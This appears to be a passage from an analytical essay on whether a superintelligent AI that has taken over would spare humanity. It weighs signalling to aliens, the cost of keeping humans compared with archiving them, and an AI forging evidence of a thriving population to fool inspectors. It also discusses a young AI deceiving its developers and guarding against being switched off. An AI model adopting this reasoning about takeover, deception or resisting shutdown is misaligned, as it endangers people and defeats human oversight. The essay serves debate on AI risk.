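Even if no alien received the broadcast, a future AI would probably read about it. The post suggests that this alone might lead a superintelligence to give more weight to evolved aliens when it decides what to do with people. Turchin hopes his own message will have a similar effect, and estimates that publishing it improves humanity's chances of survival by on the order of 1%.

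A text could influence an AI by giving it an argument or by shaping its goals and habits during training. An argument is unlikely to make much difference to a superintelligence, which could think of it on its own. Turchin mostly writes for what he calls a Young AI, which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent and might not have thought the question through.

Even if the arguments were bad, a model trained on many accounts of AIs sparing their makers might come to treat that as normal behaviour. But training could also do harm. Turchin says much of the writing on AI risk describes how an AI could deceive its owners and seize power, and worries that a Young AI might take this as what people expect of it. Letters that beg an AI not to kill everyone could have the same effect.

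Early tests give some idea of how language models respond to text about cosmic observers. A researcher used AI models to draft two sets of principles, one treating a cosmic host as 10% likely to exist and the other as 90% likely. Several models then used these principles to answer 30 moral dilemmas, many of which set human welfare against some larger cosmic stake. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence, and sided with the cosmic host more often with the 90% version. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally prioritised reducing suffering, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans.

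The models received the principles as instructions, so these results don't show what the same text would do as training data. They suggest that some models would be much harder to influence than others. They also suggest that trying to protect humanity by making AIs think about alien observers could backfire. The 90% version gave human welfare much less weight than the 10% version did, so an AI that took the cosmic host more seriously might end up caring less about people.

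## Whether other agents would believe the signal

Sparing humans for the sake of its reputation helps an AI only if other agents draw the conclusion it wants. Aliens who found living humans under a powerful AI would wonder whether it had kept them because it honours agreements or because it was treacherous and wanted to look honourable.

The economist Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied the same problem between employers and job applicants. In his example, an employer can't tell workers who are worth 2 units to the firm from workers who are worth 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but less productive workers find it harder, so *y* units of it cost them *y* and cost more productive workers half that. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the required education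 if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and more productive workers will if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart with any requirement between 1 and 2.

Now replace the workers with two AIs. The trustworthy one would keep an agreement even when it could profit by breaking it, and the untrustworthy one would not. Before meeting anyone, each decides how much to leave to the species that built it. Aliens later see what it left and decide whether to trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their trust is worth 10 units to either AI, and that each star system left to humans costs the trustworthy AI 1 unit and the untrustworthy AI 2. If aliens trust any AI that left its makers at least *n* star systems, the trustworthy AI will do so when

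10 − n > 0, so n < 10

and the untrustworthy AI will refuse when

10 − 2n < 0, so n > 5

| Star systems that aliens require | Net gain to the trustworthy AI | Net gain to the untrustworthy AI | Who spares humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | Both |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | Both |
| 7 | 3 | −4 | Only the trustworthy AI |
| 11 | −1 | −12 | Neither |

Sparing humans distinguishes the trustworthy AI from the untrustworthy one only if the aliens require a sacrifice of more than five star systems and fewer than ten. More generally, the untrustworthy AI has to lose more from the sacrifice than it would gain from being trusted, and the trustworthy AI has to lose less than it would gain.

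People who hope that an AI would spare humanity usually stress how few of its resources humans need. That makes the AI more willing to spare them, but it also matches the first row of the table, where both AIs spare their makers and so the aliens learn nothing. Some supporters accept this and compare the AI to a rich philanthropist who gives away a tiny part of a fortune to look good. They suggest that far greater generosity would be more convincing.

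### Why generosity might not help

Greater generosity helps only if the untrustworthy AI loses more by it than the trustworthy one does. Spence calls this his critical assumption, since without it everyone responds to the employer's offer in the same way. The assumption is plausible for education, because able students learn faster. But an untrustworthy gold maximiser gives up as much gold as a trustworthy one when it leaves a star system to humans. If each star system were worth 1 unit to both AIs, both would leave up to nine to humans, and the aliens still couldn't tell them apart.

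A trustworthy AI might lose less by sparing humans than an untrustworthy one would. It might care slightly about its makers, which would offset part of the loss, while an untrustworthy AI might be planning a surprise attack and need every nearby star for it. The most promising difference is patience. An AI that spares humans gives up resources now in return for trust that may come hundreds of millions of years later, so the trade is worse for an impatient AI. Patient agents also tend to keep agreements, because they care more about the future dealings they would lose by cheating. However, an AI that has spent millions of years crossing space has already shown great patience, and a patient AI can also plan a betrayal that takes a very long time.

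A dishonest AI might also gain more from being trusted than an honest one. Both would benefit from a border treaty by avoiding a war, but the dishonest AI could also attack once its neighbour had lowered its defences. Suppose trust is worth 10 units to the honest AI and 15 to the dishonest one, and each loses 1 unit for every star system it gives up. If the aliens required twelve star systems, only the dishonest AI would give up that many, so extreme generosity would be a reason for suspicion.

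The AI may also have too few options. Spence notes that his signal fails if workers can get only one or three units of education, because one is too little to distinguish anybody and three is too much for anyone to find worthwhile. If the AI can only leave Earth alone or take it, leaving it alone would be a sacrifice of the right size only by luck. The AI could offer humans more than Earth, but it would have to guess how much the aliens would require.

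### What observers expect

Killing humans might make an AI look untrustworthy even if sparing them proves nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all AIs are trustworthy and that either kind loses 1 unit by sparing humans. If aliens can't tell whether an AI is trustworthy, they deal with it cautiously, and the AI gains 5 units. If they are sure it is untrustworthy, they refuse to deal with it.

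| What aliens believe | Gain to an AI that spares its makers | Gain to an AI that kills its makers |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI spares its makers unless it is untrustworthy | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| How an AI treats its makers is irrelevant | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 |

With the first belief, both kinds of AI spare their makers, because an AI that killed them would lose everything it might have gained from contact. Both kinds kill their makers without penalty under the second belief. Either pattern can last, because no AI would benefit from changing its behaviour alone. Spence found both patterns in his job market. In one, every worker gets an education because anyone without it would look unproductive, and the employer learns nothing from it. In the other, nobody gets an education, so the employer never meets an educated worker who could prove the belief wrong.

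An AI could try to break the second pattern by sparing its makers in the hope that aliens would take this as a sign of honesty. If they trusted it completely, it would gain 9 units instead of 5. But a dishonest AI would gain just as much by doing the same, so the aliens would have no reason to take it as a sign of honesty.

The good-faith argument can therefore work even if sparing humans takes few resources, but only if the aliens expect AIs to spare their makers. The AI has to choose before it knows what they believe. If it thinks the probability that they expect this is *p*, it gains 4 by sparing humans and an average of 5 × (1 − *p*) by killing them, so it should spare them if *p* is more than one in five. The threshold would fall if humans needed fewer resources or the penalty were larger.

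It is hard to say how high *p* should be. The employers in Spence's model hire new workers every year and correct their beliefs as they see how those workers perform. An alien power might meet one new AI in a hundred million years, so its beliefs could stay wrong for a long time. The first AIs to expand would also have had to decide whether to keep their makers alive before meeting anyone who might punish them. If most of them killed their makers, they would be unlikely to see the same act as a sign of dishonesty in others.

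On the other hand, some AIs may care about their makers and would spare them whatever anyone else thought. Aliens who met an AI that had killed its makers would then know at least that it was not one of these. If AIs of this kind were also known to keep their agreements, dishonest AIs would copy them by sparing their own makers, and this could become the norm. But an AI that cares about its makers is not necessarily a good neighbour, because it might want the aliens' stars for its makers.

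### Faking the evidence

The aliens would learn about humanity mostly from the AI, which could deceive them in several ways. It could kill everyone and send pictures of a thriving Earth. It could keep an archive and rebuild a population shortly before the aliens arrived. Or it could keep real people and alter their brains so that they always seemed content.

Any of these would undermine the signalling game. In the first table, an untrustworthy AI loses 4 units if it leaves seven star systems to humans. If it could fake seven inhabited star systems for 1 unit, it would gain 9 units. The aliens could foresee this and ignore the evidence. Even an honest AI would then have no reason to spare humans as a signal. Supporters of the good-faith argument concede that this is one of its weaker points.

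The AI would probably have plenty of time to prepare for an inspection. Suppose its ships meet aliens 500 million light years from Earth, and the aliens send inspectors at 90% of the speed of light. A light-speed warning sent as the inspectors left would reach Earth about 56 million years before them (ignoring the expansion of the universe). That is more than enough time to grow a human population from stored genomes and let it build cities.

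A good forgery might take a lot of resources, though. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from *indices*, which they cannot, and he counts a criminal record as an index because nobody can alter what they have already done. A massacre would also be an index if the AI could not hide it. To convince another superintelligence, the AI might have to invent millions of years of graves, genetic changes and family quarrels that all fitted together, and it could be easier to let people produce that record themselves. An AI would fake humanity's survival only if that used fewer resources than letting people live, so the claim that humans need very little is more helpful here than in the signalling game.

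If this reply is right, the AI has reason to avoid only the harms that the aliens would detect. If they ask to meet some humans but never investigate the past, a population rebuilt last century will satisfy them. If they verify that humanity has survived continuously but can't recognise human misery, the AI has no reason to prevent it. An AI that treated people well would have a strong incentive to invite outside observers and keep durable records. But aliens who had never met a free human might not know what a contented one was like, and the AI could have trained the humans who described contentment to them.

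### Earth's old radio signals

Some people who have written letters to a future AI suggest that aliens who had picked up Earth's radio signals could use them to tell survivors from recently made humans. The AI could not take back or change a broadcast that had already left Earth.

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) dates the first radio message to 1895. Radio travels at the speed of light, so by October 2026 that message could have travelled about 131 light years, and a television programme from 1956 about 70. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a circle 131 light years in radius covers about seven millionths of its disc. Aliens farther away than that can't have received any of our radio signals yet.

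But Earth's old broadcasts would always stay ahead of the AI's ships, so they would already have passed any aliens the AI reached in the distant future. The more serious problem is that the signals get weaker as they spread out. Sheikh and colleagues calculated how far away instruments like ours, including some planned but not yet built, could detect Earth's signals.

| Signal from Earth | Greatest distance for detection, in light years |
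|---|---|
| Radar aimed at planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| Transmissions to spacecraft from NASA's Deep Space Network | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution in the atmosphere | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The strongest signals are narrow beams, which *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) compares to pins sticking out of a pincushion. Most planets would never be in the path of one. The beams also carry very little information about people.

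Estimates of detection range vary greatly for signals that spread more widely. Airport radar might be detectable from 200 light years away, according to preliminary results in the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025), although Sheikh and colleagues had ranked aircraft radar between mobile networks and the Deep Space Network in power. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) cites ranges of about 25 light years for television and about 100 for radio. But according to a calculation in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), Australia's Parkes telescope could not detect television signals even from Alpha Centauri, about four light years away. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) puts the range of Earth's accidental signals at a few light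 years at best.

Aliens could build far larger telescopes than ours. A telescope's range grows with the square root of its collecting area, so seeing a thousand times further takes a million times the area. The radio array in Sheikh and colleagues' calculation has 197 dishes with a total area of about 33,000 square metres. A similar array with a million times that area, slightly more than the area of Belgium, could in principle detect our mobile networks from 4,000 light years away. One slightly larger than Africa could detect them from the other side of the galaxy. A civilization that surrounds stars with energy collectors could build an array that large, although background noise would make detection harder than this scaling suggests.

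The aliens would also have to be listening at the right time. If an AI took over in 2035, the radio signals humanity sent before the takeover would form a shell 140 light years thick, which would take 140 years to pass any given planet. Aliens who were not recording that part of the sky during those years would miss the signals and could never catch up with them.

A recording might still not tell them much. Individual television signals could reveal how Earth rotates, where its transmitters are and perhaps something about its culture, according to *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023). But signals weaken with distance, and aliens may be able to detect one that is too weak to decipher. Earth's signals have also become harder to recognise. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, describes a shift over the past fifty years from a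 few powerful transmitters to huge numbers of weak ones, whose combined output resembles noise. He proposes observing for about 1,000 hours with future arrays. These could detect a civilization that produces a thousand times as much of this noise as Earth from about 330 light years away. By the same calculation, they could detect Earth from only about 10 light years away.

Even perfect recordings of Earth's broadcasts would not show aliens whether humans survived the AI's takeover, because the AI would control every transmitter from then on. It could keep broadcasting new programmes after everyone was dead. If it let Earth go quiet, the aliens might attribute the silence to better technology. The recordings could prove that people once lived on Earth, but the AI would probably admit that anyway. Checking humans' memories against the recordings would expose only a careless forgery, because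 humans rebuilt from a good archive would remember the old programmes too.

Aliens who had been watching Earth from nearby would be much harder to fool. A probe in the solar system could have recorded the killing, and the AI could not be sure of finding every probe beforehand. This is the best version of the letter writers' claim, but it holds only if the aliens have already come here.

### Inspecting minds instead

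Yudkowsky and Soares think that advanced AIs would have better ways to establish trust. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their online supplement, they suggest that two AIs might examine each other's minds to check whether they are honest. If that were too difficult, each could redesign itself so that the other could easily see that it was trustworthy. They could also oversee the building of a third AI that both trusted to represent their joint interests. That AI might, for example, control the weapons along a border, so that neither side had to rely on the other's promises.

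In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does even better by betraying the other, so both usually betray. This can change if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. If each program is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and to betray otherwise, both will cooperate. *Proof of Collusion*, a forum post whose author calls its arguments unfinished, discusses how future AIs might use modern cryptography to extend this kind of cooperation.

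If aliens could check directly whether an AI would respect a border, they would have little need to ask how it had treated humans. In Spence's model of the job market, good workers can end up worse off than if nobody used education as a signal, because they spend so much to prove themselves. A trustworthy AI would probably likewise prefer opening its records to giving away seven star systems, if inspection took few resources.

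Supporters of sparing humans reply that it is dangerous for an AI to open its mind to another agent. The other agent might be stronger, and it could learn the AI's abilities, goals and weaknesses. It might also display a harmless mind while hiding its real aims. If aligning AIs is as difficult as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the AI should expect many alien AIs to have betrayed their own makers in this way. Living humans are evidence that outsiders can examine without either AI exposing its mind.

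The reply is right that inspection would not be simple. An AI spread across thousands of star systems could show visitors one honest copy of itself while another commanded the fleet. But some methods don't require an AI to take the risk of exposing its own mind. Two AIs could build a third together, and they would only need to understand the new one. *Proof of Collusion* mentions cryptographic tools such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Nobody knows how to prove a statement as complicated as "this AI will respect the border", but a superintelligence might find a way.

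The reply also overstates how reliable the evidence from humans is. An alien AI that could fake a whole mind well enough to fool a superintelligence could surely fake a few billion contented people, so if our AI should distrust the mind it sees, it should distrust the population too. Even imperfect inspection of an AI's mind would make humans redundant as evidence if it were more reliable than observing how the AI treats them, which is a low standard.

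Humans might still be useful evidence early in contact, before two AIs have agreed on any inspection, or for observers too far away to examine anything else. Even then, the AIs could start with small exchanges and raise the stakes as each kept its word, which would give each side direct evidence of how the other treats its partners.

If aliens can read an AI's memories, they can find out whether it killed its makers, even if it later rebuilt a human population. Mind inspection would therefore give an AI more reason to spare people if it feared punishment from aliens who cared about them, although it would not need to spare them to prove its honesty. The AI could try to limit the inspection to the parts of its mind that concern the treaty, but aliens who cared about its makers could insist on seeing the rest.

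Successors are a simpler case than aliens, because the AI would design their minds and could inspect them before giving them any power. Successors would also inherit the AI's records, which would make it harder for the AI to deceive them about what had happened to humanity.

### Whether kindness to the weak shows honesty towards equals

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if the aliens were certain humans had survived and were well, this would imply almost nothing about how the AI would treat the aliens themselves. If you saw a man take eggs from his hen, you would not conclude that he steals from people.

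Governments also mostly don't judge whether another country will keep its agreements by how it treats animals, even in a dispute as bitter as the one over Japanese whaling. Australians thought that killing whales was wrong, and their government took Japan to the International Court of Justice over it and won in 2014. The two countries still signed a trade agreement a few months later.

Turchin's comparison with pets and employees works for people because human character is fairly consistent, so someone who is cruel when he can get away with it may also be cruel to you. It is much less clear that an AI would be this consistent. An AI straight out of training might have general habits that affected how it treated everyone, but a superintelligence that had redesigned itself for millions of years could follow one rule for its makers, another for equals and a third for equals who had become weak.

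The aliens would also learn how the AI came to power, perhaps after lying to its developers for years. Aliens of equal power considering a treaty with it would probably give more weight to its betrayal of people who trusted it than to its decision to spare them afterwards.

Human survival would be more reassuring to aliens who expected to lose a war against the AI. If the AI had killed its makers, these aliens might fight to the end and destroy much of what it wanted to capture, but if it had left its makers a planet, they might surrender in the hope of similar terms. Besieging armies have often spared towns that surrendered, to encourage others to do the same. The AI therefore has some reason to spare humans even if nobody takes their survival as a sign of honesty. But it could also offer the aliens good terms directly and keep its word to the first few who accepted.

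## What each option costs and how large a benefit would justify it

A weak reason for sparing humans would be enough if a superintelligence had to give up almost nothing to spare them. In all the published estimates, it would give up only a tiny share of what it could own, but people disagree about whether a tiny share of something so large is a small loss.

### Matter and sunlight

Turchin starts from the International Space Station, which by his figures weighs 300 tons and houses six people, or 50 tons each. He assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons a person, so a habitat for everyone would weigh roughly 100 billion tons. Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tons and makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. The habitat would therefore use

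100 billion ÷ (2 × 6 × 10²¹) ≈ 1 part in 120 billion

of that matter. The arithmetic is right, and the answer stays tiny if the 10 tons is too optimistic. At the space station's 50 tons a person, the share would be about 1 in 30 billion.

Leaving people on Earth would use far more matter, because the AI would have to do without half of the nearby rock. Turchin expects that an AI in a hurry to surround the Sun with energy collectors would take Earth apart, even though Earth's gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroid belt. The AI would also give up some sunlight. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 part in 2.2 billion. That figure is correct, since it equals the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit.

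### Delay

These shares are of one solar system, but the AI could reach many galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about a future in which humans survive without power, puts the number at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars, an AI that gave humanity the Sun for good would lose one star in 400 billion billion.

Lost time would cost the AI much more. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move out of reach for ever each year. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year a year. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost in a year is about

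3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 part in 5.5 billion

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives nearly the same figure, one part in five billion.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats delay as the main disadvantage to an AI of sparing people. In the comments, its author suggests that the AI could build up its industry at full speed until it was able to make shelters, then pause, probably for less than a month, while it moved everyone inside. Keeping Earth habitable would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and by three years at most. If the AI's industry doubled in size every few months, doing without half of the nearby rock would delay it by roughly one doubling, or a few months, so these guesses are at least consistent with Earth's large mass.

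| Delay to expansion | What might cause it | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Keeping Earth habitable, at the high end | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 1 year | Keeping Earth habitable | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 month | Moving everyone into shelters | 1 in 60 billion |
| 2 days | Scanning everyone, if that were very fast | 1 in 900 billion |

The post's estimate that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources therefore holds for any delay of up to five years. Its estimate of about a trillionth for keeping people only as uploads is harder to accept, because the AI would have to collect and scan eight billion people with a delay of less than two days. The author later conceded that rounding people up for scanning would take about as long as rounding them up for shelters. If so, archiving everyone would use nearly as many resources as keeping everyone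 alive, and the AI would have less reason to prefer uploads to living humans than the original figures suggest.

A cruder archive would avoid most of the delay. The discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the possibility that a stingy superintelligence would keep only genetic data and the contents of the internet. It could later restart humanity from these without collecting anybody first.

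### How many people a sample needs

The AI could also keep a living sample of people, so that it would have to round up far fewer. Research on generation ships gives some idea of how small a group could sustain itself. These are spacecraft whose crews would have children and die on the way to another star, and they would get no newcomers either.

According to *HERITAGE* (2017), which simulates multigenerational space crews, the anthropologist John Moore calculated that a 200-year voyage should start with 150 to 180 people. Another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, considered a few hundred far too low. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), he recommended 40,000 for a voyage of about 150 years, within a range of 14,000 to 44,000. He wanted the crew to stay healthy despite inbreeding and at least one severe disaster. In Space.com's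 *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*, he argued against sending only the bare minimum.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage with a disaster along the way that killed 30% of the crew. When women had a fixed average of two children, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300 years, because two children are too few when some people are infertile or die young. In later simulations, women could have three children on average, but nobody could conceive once a yearly count showed that the ship was 90% full. With these rules and limits on inbreeding, 98 founders were enough for every simulated voyage to succeed. Marin and Beluffi normally ran 100 voyages for each set of conditions, so the real failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

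The estimates differ mainly because a population can be smaller if someone closely controls who has children. An AI with stored genomes could add genetic variety at any time, so it might need even fewer than 98 people. At 10 tons of habitat per person, 98 people would need about 1,000 tons and 40,000 would need 400,000 tons. Eight billion people is 200,000 times Smith's safe figure of 40,000.

A sample of this size would satisfy most of the AI's scientific interest in people. If the AI wants to know how many people have some trait, the typical error from a random sample of *n* people is

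√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the share who have it. For a trait that half of people have, 1,000 people give an error of about 1.6 percentage points and 40,000 give 0.25. Keeping all the rest would remove only that last quarter of a point. A group of 40,000 also has a 98% chance of including somebody with a trait that occurs in one person in 10,000. The best argument for a larger sample is that stock markets, large armies and national politics don't exist in a small town. Studying them might take millions of people, but that is still a small fraction of humanity.

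The reputational argument may require keeping more people alive. Observers who care only that a species survives might be satisfied with 98 survivors, but those who count victims would give the AI almost no credit for saving a sample of any size. An AI that doesn't know which kind of observer it will meet has some reason to spare everyone, particularly if doing so would delay it by only a month. The case for keeping billions of people alive therefore depends almost entirely on reputation.

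### Whether a billionth is a small price

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that sparing Earth would use a tiny share of the AI's income. He points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

A critic of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made a similar objection. Even if preserving Earth takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, that may be an entire galaxy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would spend the whole grocery budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless they wanted variety. Similarly, an AI that likes humans a little but likes gold more would turn the galaxy into gold. This assumes the AI values resources linearly, so that its billionth galaxy is worth as much as its first.

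The post's author replied that the post was about a different kind of caring. Some people would give a fixed share of their wealth to a cause even if they learned they were far richer than they had thought, and an AI might do the same. Another critic thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share this human insensitivity to scale. The author found it plausible that a superintelligence would not value everything linearly, but accepted that one that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans.

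One commenter estimated the absolute amount of computing an AI would give up to keep one person alive. The commenter assumed that a person needs 100 times their own weight in supplies and equipment, or about 8 tons in total, and that the AI could use that matter to compute at a rate of 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram. Keeping the person alive for one second would then mean forgoing nearly 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter compared to 3 billion years of work by every computer now in existence. The quantity of matter is nearly the same as in Turchin's estimate. The loss seems enormous compared with the capacity of today's computers, but negligible compared with the AI's total resources.

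The critics are right that a linear AI would not give up a galaxy because of a slight preference for people. But the arguments about information and reputation don't depend on the AI liking people. Under these arguments, sparing humans would help the AI make more gold, so the benefit is measured in the same units as the loss, and a linear AI would give up one galaxy if doing so gained it two.

The size of the AI's resources affects both what it would give up by sparing humans and what it would gain. With 4 billion galaxies at stake, lowering the chance of losing everything by one in a billion is worth four galaxies on average, while a year's delay loses less than one. An AI that valued each extra galaxy less than the last would give up even more for protection. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, giving up a small share of them would reduce its satisfaction by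 only about half that share. It would therefore give up about twice as much as an AI that valued every galaxy equally to avoid the same chance of total loss. But either AI would also consider whether using the galaxy for better defences would make it safer than sparing humans would.

### When the benefit exceeds the cost

Turchin writes the value of keeping humans to the AI as a sum:

value of preserving humans = value of satisfying the owners of a simulation + value of other uses for humans + value of honouring acausal deals − value of permanently removing the risk from humans − value of humans' atoms and habitat

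The first term covers the chance that the AI is living in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats people. The third covers bargains with agents that the AI can never contact, where each side acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Turchin argues that the total will be above zero at every stage of the AI's growth. As the AI spreads through space, Earth's atoms become a smaller share of its resources and humans become less dangerous to it.

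He is probably right that the burden of keeping humans shrinks, but the benefits could shrink just as quickly. For example, once the AI has studied real aliens, it has less to learn from humans. He also suggests that humans are worth at least 1% of all the resources available to the AI, but offers no calculation to support this. Finally, he compares keeping humans only with killing them for good, although the AI could also keep an archive.

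To include the archive, the sum should count only what living humans would add to it. They are the better choice when

I + q × G > C + r × L

Every value here is a share of the AI's reachable resources.

- *I* is the value of the information that living humans would provide and the archive would not.
- *q* is the probability that sparing humans improves how some other agent treats the AI, when an archive would not have done so.
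- *G* is what the AI gains if that happens.
- *C* is the extra cost of keeping humans alive instead of archiving them.
- *r* is the probability that humans seriously interfere with the AI, for instance by building a rival.
- *L* is what the AI loses if they do.

The shelters use about 17 trillionths of the AI's resources and an archive uses 1 trillionth, so *C*, the extra resources the shelters need, is 16 trillionths. The remaining values are invented: the extra information is worth 1 trillionth, better treatment by other agents is worth 1% of everything, and a successful human rival would take everything. The table shows how large *q* has to be.

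| Probability *r* that humans build a successful rival | Smallest *q* that favours living humans |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 600 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in 10 |

The cost of the shelters affects the answer only in the first row. In the second row, the risk from humans is about sixty times as large as that cost. Even if the AI accepted a year's delay to keep Earth habitable, the threshold in that row would rise only from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 8 million. The size of the risk from humans therefore usually matters more than whether sparing them costs a billionth or a trillionth.

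An AI with complete control of Earth could probably make *r* very small, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. He was replying to Soares, who thinks removing people would be easier than monitoring them and asks in *But why would the AI kill us?*, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

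If so, the decision depends on *q*. Somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance of meeting powerful aliens, and a 10% chance that those aliens would care enough about living humans, gets a *q* of 1%. That is well above what the first three rows require. But *q* counts only agents who could tell a restored population from one that had never died and would treat the two differently. It should also be reduced for agents with the opposite preference. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that some aliens might prefer a pristine stored copy of humanity to people whose ancestors had spent millions of years in poor conditions.

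Opinions about these agents differ widely. The post gives about a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping humans alive, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. The commenter would have put the chance that trade saves people from something like death below 1%, if not for the possibility of being wrong about the whole subject. Even 1% would be more than enough for most of the cases in the table. But if nearly all of those agents would accept an archive, the relevant *q* could be thousands or millions of times lower, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

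If keeping humans alive brought no reputational benefit and carried a one in a billion risk, the facts missing from the archive would have to be worth about a billionth of everything, or four galaxies, to justify it. They might be worth that much if one of them could prevent a war with aliens, but the AI would need some reason to expect such a fact.

### When sparing humans is expensive

All of these estimates assume that the AI doesn't mind waiting. *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, another forum discussion, says that if the AI has no discount rate, leaving Earth to humans might take about a trillionth of its concern, give or take a few orders of magnitude. An AI with a discount rate values gold made next year less than gold made today. At 5% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it will make by about 0.4%, which is 250 million times the loss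 for an AI with no discount rate.

Impatience also removes much of the benefit. If an AI discounted the future by only one part in a million a year, it would value a reputation that became useful in 100 million years at less than a trillionth of a trillionth of what it would eventually be worth. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they care less about the distant future and are more willing to accept a deal from humans today. That would not help people if an impatient AI took over anyway.

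A race between AIs is probably a bigger danger. Suppose that two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. It ends up half the size of its rival. If they divide the universe in proportion to their size, its share falls from a half to a third, so it loses a sixth of everything instead of 1 part in 60 billion. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Both AIs would do better if they agreed to pause together, but each would have to trust the other to stop. In his reply to Christiano, Soares says he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, races would be rare, and the assumption of a single AI in complete control would be realistic.

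That AI may still have faced the choice before it had complete control. Turchin thinks an AI is most dangerous to people when it is young, because they can still switch it off. He estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for it than going without human atoms. Such an AI might belong in the table's last row or below it, where only a large and likely reputational benefit could save people. But he argues that mass killing would provoke resistance, and that the AI could protect itself more safely by building machines that no human weapon could damage. He also suggests that it could win people's cooperation by selling them treatments for ageing.

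This advice is reasonable for an AI that can grow stronger unnoticed. It is less convincing for one that has already been discovered, or that could kill nearly everyone with a virus before they could react. Such an AI might also be unable to archive people first. The instrumental case for sparing humans is therefore weakest when the AI has the most reason to attack them.

### Inventing reasons to kill

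If a 1 in 10 million chance of some benefit is reason enough for a superintelligence to spare humanity, it is just as easy to invent an equally unlikely reason to kill everyone. For example, some aliens might punish AIs that let their makers live, or an unknown power might regard humans as a disease. The commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a small chance of heaven is worth so much, which has to allow for many gods who want different things.

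The AI would have to weigh the two sets of stories against each other. Suppose it thinks sparing humans has a 1 in a million chance of leading to better treatment and a 0.9 in a million chance of leading to treatment that is worse by the same amount. The difference is 1 in 10 million, which is the threshold in the table's second row. A small mistake about either probability would change the decision.

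The AI could instead ignore all very small probabilities, including a one in a billion chance that humans would build a rival. But if *q* is also too small to count, the AI would compare only the extra information with the extra resources required, which are 1 trillionth and 16 trillionths in the example, and would choose the archive. Turchin answers that some of his probabilities are not small, and puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation above one half if it accepts an argument by Bostrom, but that doesn't make encounters with aliens any more likely.

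His reply to the symmetry objection is better, and rests on option value. An AI that spares humans can wait to learn whether aliens approve of them and still kill them later. A good archive would weaken this reply but not defeat it.

The estimates give this reply some support, because nearly all of what the AI would lose by sparing humans comes from the initial delay. Killing them a century later wouldn't recover that loss and would save only the upkeep of a few shelters. So if people survived the first few months, the AI would have little to gain from killing them unless they became dangerous or it met somebody who wanted them dead.

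However, the AI would have to accept the delay when it knew least about the universe, and the reply fails if killing humans would help the AI only if done soon. If humans might secretly build a rival next month, the AI can't safely postpone the decision until next year. Turchin says the AI could make this risk as low as it likes. That may be true of a mature superintelligence but not of a young AI.

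### What the survivors would get

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humans could live very well on a tiny share of the AI's resources if it cared about them slightly. According to the post, a mature superintelligence would have no reason to make humans' lives worse because, unlike farmed animals, they would be of no use to those in charge. That reasoning does not apply to an AI that keeps humans because it can use them.

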